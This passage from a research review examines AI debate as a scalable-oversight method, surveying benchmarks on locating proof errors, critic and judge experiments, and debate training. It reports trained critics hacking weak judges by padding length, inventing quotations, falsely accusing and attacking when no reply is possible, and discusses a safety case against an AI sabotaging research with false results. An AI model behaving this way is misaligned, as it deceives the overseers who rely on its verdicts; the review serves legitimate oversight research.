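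When OpenAI announced the idea that year, it hoped that debaters could narrow much longer arguments to a claim the judge could settle directly. Language models can now produce long arguments, but researchers have hardly tested whether debate can narrow them in this way. The only published attempt appears to be Guan and Hou's. They used small Llama models for prover-estimator debate, and the estimator's estimates did not improve reliably. Nobody seems to have used language models to run doubly-efficient debate or the recursive debates that Barnes and Christiano tried with people. Li and colleagues describe the setups of earlier experiments with language models as "inspired by" the theoretical protocols.

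The remaining experiments test two premises separately: whether a model can find a wrong step, and whether a judge decides better after hearing about one.

### Finding the first wrong step

Most of the evidence about finding flaws comes from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on where a proof goes wrong. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions, mostly to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps and rejected 42%.

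*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used proofs of 350 olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level ones, all written by the older model GPT-4o. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assembled 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. It favoured proofs on which a checking model changed its verdict between runs, so the collection is harder than a typical sample.

| Proofs | Model checking them | Right about whether there is an error | Also right about where it is |
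|---|---|---|---|
| 200 olympiad solutions | GPT-5 | 90% | 71% |
| 350 olympiad-style proofs | GPT-5.4 | 88% | 72% |
| 200 university-level proofs | GPT-5.4 | 87% | 75% |
| Flawed proofs among the 888 | GPT-5.5 | 73% | 55% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Each score in the first row averages the model's accuracy on valid solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. The scores in the last row cover only flawed proofs, and the second score there also required the model's explanation to match the experts'.

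In every row, the model is better at detecting an error than at locating it. For 16% of the olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly said there was an error but named the wrong step. Bob has a more severe version of this problem when he faces an obfuscated argument. The model still does much better than chance. Solutions in the first row average about nine steps, so a random guess would find the first error about one time in nine.

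Pandit and colleagues found that weaker models mostly fail differently, by marking nearly every step as correct. Some strong models also miss many errors. In tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs but rejected only 38% of flawed ones.

Under pointing, Bob can name any step that doesn't follow from its inputs, so if he overlooks the first mistake he may still win by naming a later one. But he loses if he names a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. The annotators for Pandit and colleagues marked such steps as wrong too, so GPT-5's score of 87% for labelling individual steps doesn't show whether it can tell a new error from one carried over from an earlier step.

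Kong and colleagues had their experts separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as slips in notation, because the earliest error in a proof is not always the one that matters. Bob can point to either kind, so he could defeat an essentially sound proof by finding a slip, unless the rules let Alice correct it.

Bob may also see errors that aren't there. GPT-5.5 accepted only 79% of the valid proofs in the same collection. False alarms are a problem for any plan that repeats a check many times and rejects the claim after one failure. Kong and colleagues' own automatic checker uses such a rule. It examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If each check wrongly rejected 21% of valid proofs, independently of the others, only 15% would pass all eight. Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the checker's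 training data to make it less likely to reject valid work.

In a debate, a false alarm does not hurt Alice if the judge examines the step and sees that it is sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes using a second model to check the problems that a first model reports in a proof. This check removed most of the invented problems. Like the judge, the second model assesses an alleged flaw instead of searching for one.

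### Writing out what each step depends on

*FaithSieve* is also the best available test of whether it helps to make each step checkable on its own. The system of Wang and colleagues works in stages:

1. A language model splits the proof into small moves. For each move, it writes out the assumptions and the goal before and after.
2. It looks for suspicious moves, selects the earliest along with a few that come before it, and turns them into explicit claims.
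3. It translates each claim into Lean. Purely numerical claims go to a calculator program instead.
4. A separate check compares the Lean statement with the original claim and sends it back for revision if the meaning has changed.
5. A prover tries to prove the claim, or to refute it if it looked false.
6. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it.

With this procedure, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or recognised that there was none, in 81% of the olympiad-style proofs, up from 72%, and in 84.5% of the university-level ones, up from 75%.

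When the researchers used the larger steps of the original proofs instead of the small moves, the olympiad score fell to 61%, lower than when GPT-5.4 just read each proof and named a step. One problem with larger steps is that a powerful prover can bypass the mistake. If a proof argues from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either move was valid.

The comparison in stage 4 matters too, because a Lean proof is worthless if it proves something else. Wang and colleagues score each translation with

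S = √(P × C) × H,

where P measures how much of the assumptions it preserves, C does the same for the conclusion, and H covers the meaning as a whole. All three lie between 0 and 1. A translation that kept only half of the assumptions but was otherwise perfect would score about 0.71. When the researchers relaxed this check, the system gave the right verdict on only 71% of the olympiad-style proofs.

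These results support the idea that a step is easier to judge when someone has written out its inputs. But they come from mathematics, where the inputs are definite, and even there they vary by subject. On university-level proofs, the system was right on all 40 problems in linear algebra but only 60% of the 30 in convex analysis.

Some errors take more work to find than others, even in very simple proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes proofs in which each step rewrites an expression by a stated rule. Models had less trouble finding the error when the rule didn't apply than when it applied but the proof gave the wrong result. To catch the second kind of error, a model has to work out the correct result and compare it with the one in the proof, as Bob did with the count in the prime-counting dispute.

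Strong models also disagree about where a chain first goes wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), three Claude models named the same step in 68% of cases. In the other 32%, at least one of them had the wrong step. The three were within one step of each other in 79% of all cases.

The models in all these tests are already behind the best ones available, and newer models probably find more errors. But even higher scores wouldn't show that a model can find the flaw in a long argument or in one arranged to hide it, because the tests use mistakes that models made by accident in proofs short enough to read in full.

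### When a critique helps a model judge

Once Bob has found a flaw, the judge still has to recognise it. Carro and colleagues recount that in early experiments, debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't read, but did not consistently beat direct answering when the judge had the same information as the debaters. The first setting is closer to the theory, where the chain is too long for the judge to read, but much of the benefit in those experiments may have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

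Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage by showing the judge the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the solution, and the two then argue for two rounds. The judge, a weaker model, labels the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this debate with consultancy, in which only the proposer argues.

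The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a model has to infer the rule behind a few examples of coloured grids. The score in the table is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
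| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two: the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the judges checked less once a critic joined in and summarised the disagreement as if it were testimony. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The successful pairings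 also involved the most capable models.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, they approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training, because a judge who approves a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

A single critique recovered most of the gain, and the later rounds made no measurable difference. This may be weaker evidence than it seems against long debates that narrow a dispute over many rounds, because a good critique in this experiment often gave the judge something small to check. For example, it might give an input on which the program fails, which the judge can trace without understanding the rest of the code. Such a critique resembles pointing, which also takes only one move.

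The resemblance is limited because the judge read the entire exchange and could ignore the critic's example. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer, so the experiment shows little about a Bob who tries to win with a false objection. One reader called the setup a "scaffolded grader" in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same work, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial.

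### Critics who mislead

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had two different models argue opposite sides of whether a GPT-4 response contained a mistake. For four of the six model pairs, debate scored between 14 and 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching errors. Debaters misstated what the task required and made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them.

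The two models tended to make different mistakes, so a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have made between 18% and 77% fewer errors than the better model alone.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a standard game theory model called cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself change any player's payoff. If the judge learns nothing from the messages, neither debater can gain by making theirs more informative. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the judge will do better than with no debate. The model also allows good outcomes, and the researchers accept that other experiments have found them.

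Their argument applies to messages that the judge can only believe or disbelieve. When Bob names a step and the judge checks it, a false objection fails however confidently Bob states it. The theory of narrowing relies on this difference, but narrowing helps only if the judge does the check. For example, a debater who misstates the task's requirements would lose if the judge looked them up.

Bob can struggle to persuade the judge even when he is honest and knowledgeable. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training Bob using an answer key. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when they rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge was either too noisy to learn from or too fixed on its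 first assessment.

Anthropic chose not to narrow disputes in its 2023 debate experiments. It didn't use a tree of claims or ask the judge to focus on one point. The researchers expected this to make debate less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take far more work to resolve, or become impossible to resolve.

### Human judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with people, totalling 507 judgements. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. The judge chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it.

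In the experiment with single judges and ordinary debates, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, where one AI system argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several judges did best, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Judges in the debate experiment chose between two statements, so guessing would have been right half the time. They began below that level because the researchers had arranged for about half of all judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which made the false statement seem more plausible. Debate corrected many of these mistakes, but it left judges less than eight percentage points better than chance. A training signal this noisy would need many judgements per question, and averaging them helps only with mistakes that most judges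 don't share.

Model judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. These models had less room to improve than the people did.

Discussion among copies of one model could also do harm. Minorities with the correct answer abandoned it more often than minorities with a wrong answer corrected it. This pattern reversed when the panel contained different models, which somewhat supports the theoretical case for diverse juries.

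The debates in this study were free-form. The rules required each debater to keep to one consistent line of reasoning, but not to set it out in steps that a judge could check separately. The judges read everything and then decided which statement was true. The best evidence on how people judge separate steps is still Ought's experiment with film reviews, in which human experts made the arguments.

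### Training debaters against a judge

Debaters in most of these experiments received instructions but no training. This matters because training rewards whatever wins, including tricks an untrained model would rarely try.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to debate questions about short stories that the judge could see only through quotations. This early attempt had modest success, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, puts the improvement in the judge's accuracy at about 4%.

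Kenton and his colleagues trained Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. Her best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with Bob as a critic, and 77.3% with an answer key in place of the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

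The two-point difference is small. It matters more that debate kept accuracy at its peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models and protocols. Under the word limits, Bob often won by pointing to a step that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. He had less success quibbling about the wording of problems.

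The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations and falsely accuse Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more accurate, though it had not helped with the stronger judge. Replies may therefore matter most when the judge can't check a critique unaided, the situation narrowing is meant for.

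In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw more extreme behaviour from Bob. They trained Qwen3-30B models on easier mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Alice's accuracy rose to a level between the results for consultancy and for training with an answer key. But Bob learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, he first agreed with Alice, then attacked her in the final turn, when she could no longer answer.

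Alice kept improving even though the judge's verdicts got worse, perhaps because a correct solution still had the best chance of being accepted. The plots come from a single run of each method, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gain. Wells and colleagues attribute Bob's behaviour to the rules of the game, which rewarded him only for rejection and always let him speak last. They suggest penalising him when Alice can show that an objection is spurious. Having the judge rule only on the step Bob named would be one way to do that, provided the judge could recognise a sound step.

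It is less clear how much Bob himself needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that do best with the judge. On 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematics, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of typical ones made almost no further difference. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic who wasn't trained alongside Alice did no better than no critic. This disagreement could be because selecting from a few dozen samples puts far less pressure on the judge than full training does.

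In the work by Arcadia Alignment, the debaters had no private space to think, for reasons of cost. A critic would often raise and withdraw several supposed errors before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt it. Under pointing, Bob would have lost if he had named the first of those supposed errors.

In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right. Even if Bob shows that her reasoning is flawed, her answer may be correct, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than confirming one error and removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. If the flawed step decided the debate, the judge wouldn't have to do this work, but Alice would also lose when she supported a correct answer with a faulty argument.

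They also tried having Alice write her solutions as short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster. The experiment had no Bob to choose a step, and the judge still read the whole solution, so it doesn't test pointing to a step. It suggests, though, that forcing a model to write in small steps can lower its accuracy. Arcadia Alignment next wants to test, among other things, rules that encourage debaters to split problems into simpler subclaims.

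### What a safety case would need

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would need evidence for more than the judge's accuracy. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues set out what that evidence might be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

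1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument requires debate to supply a trustworthy reward. It also depends on assumptions about whether training converges, whether it explores enough possible strategies, and whether debaters can succeed with obfuscated arguments.

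On the first claim, Kenton and colleagues compared Alice and Bob with slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, and their strategies didn't cycle. This shows that training settled, but there might be a better strategy that neither tried. A system that deliberately avoided some strategies during training would produce the same pattern.

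For the second claim, the experiments measure whether answers to mathematics problems are right, which is only part of honesty. Kenton and colleagues came a little closer to testing honesty by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, sometimes revealing in text the judge could see that she was doing it deliberately, but training taught her to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They call this a relatively mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a goal the system has learned.

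None of these training experiments tracked a system once it was in use, so they provide no evidence for the third claim. The fourth claim depends on the task. For example, a company might accept a few wrong results in a literature review but not in its payment software.

The assumption about obfuscated arguments matters most for narrowing a dispute, but it is still untested with capable models. A direct test would train Alice to build arguments whose flaw she cannot locate herself, then measure how often an equally capable Bob finds it. Researchers could plant the flaw or use problems with known answers, so they could score the debates without trusting either side.
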